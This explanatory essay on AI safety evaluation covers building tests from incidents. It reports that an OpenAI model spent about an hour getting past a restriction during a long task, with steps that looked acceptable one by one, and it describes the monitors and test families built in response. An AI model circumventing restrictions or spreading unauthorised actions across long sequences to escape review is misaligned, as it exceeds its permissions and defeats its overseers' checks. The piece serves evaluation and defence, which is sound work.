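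Existing evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods. In one case the model took about an hour to find a way past a restriction, so a test that ended after ten minutes would have recorded a pass. Some of its steps also looked acceptable individually, and what it was doing was clear only from the whole sequence. A coverage table could have listed many tests for unauthorised actions without revealing either problem.

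OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

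This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gives no counts, and it designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so the replay shows little about how the safeguards would handle a different kind of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. OpenAI says that progress on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is the right thing to check, but the claim would be more convincing with figures.

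### From one incident to a family of tests

If a model passes the original prompt after an incident, that is weak evidence that the failure has been fixed. The model may have passed by chance. The developer may also have trained it on that prompt or blocked the exact wording, and the same request in other words may still work. Mitra's replays of old attacks rarely succeeded, even on models that were still vulnerable to new ones.

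A better method is to work out what caused the failure and test the cause. Suppose a model helped the man from the first section hide tracking software on his wife's phone because he said he was worried about her safety. The team would first check that explanation by removing the worry from the prompt and running both versions many times. If the model fails only when the user expresses concern, the family of tests should keep the concern and vary the other details. The person being tracked could be an employee or an elderly parent, the device could be a car, the request could be in Hindi, or the user could reveal his purpose only in the fifth message.

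The family also needs similar requests that the model should help with, such as a woman asking how to find tracking software on her own phone, so that a blanket refusal doesn't count as a fix. For an agent, the equivalent is a task where the user really has given permission for the action.

Twelve situations in five wordings each make 60 test cases, but the wordings are near-duplicates, so it is safer to count them as 12 independent tests. If the model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 22%, compared with 95% for a single prompt. The team should give some of the situations to the engineers repairing the model and hold back the rest, to check whether the repair generalises or the model has only memorised the cases it was repaired on. It should also run all 60 cases on the older version to find out whether the fault is new. Tests built on one model's failures tend to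 make its successors look safer than they are.

If the incident fits none of the existing categories, the taxonomy needs a new one. The new category's first test cases will all come from a single incident, so the team should look for similar failures with other tools and other kinds of users before counting the category as covered.
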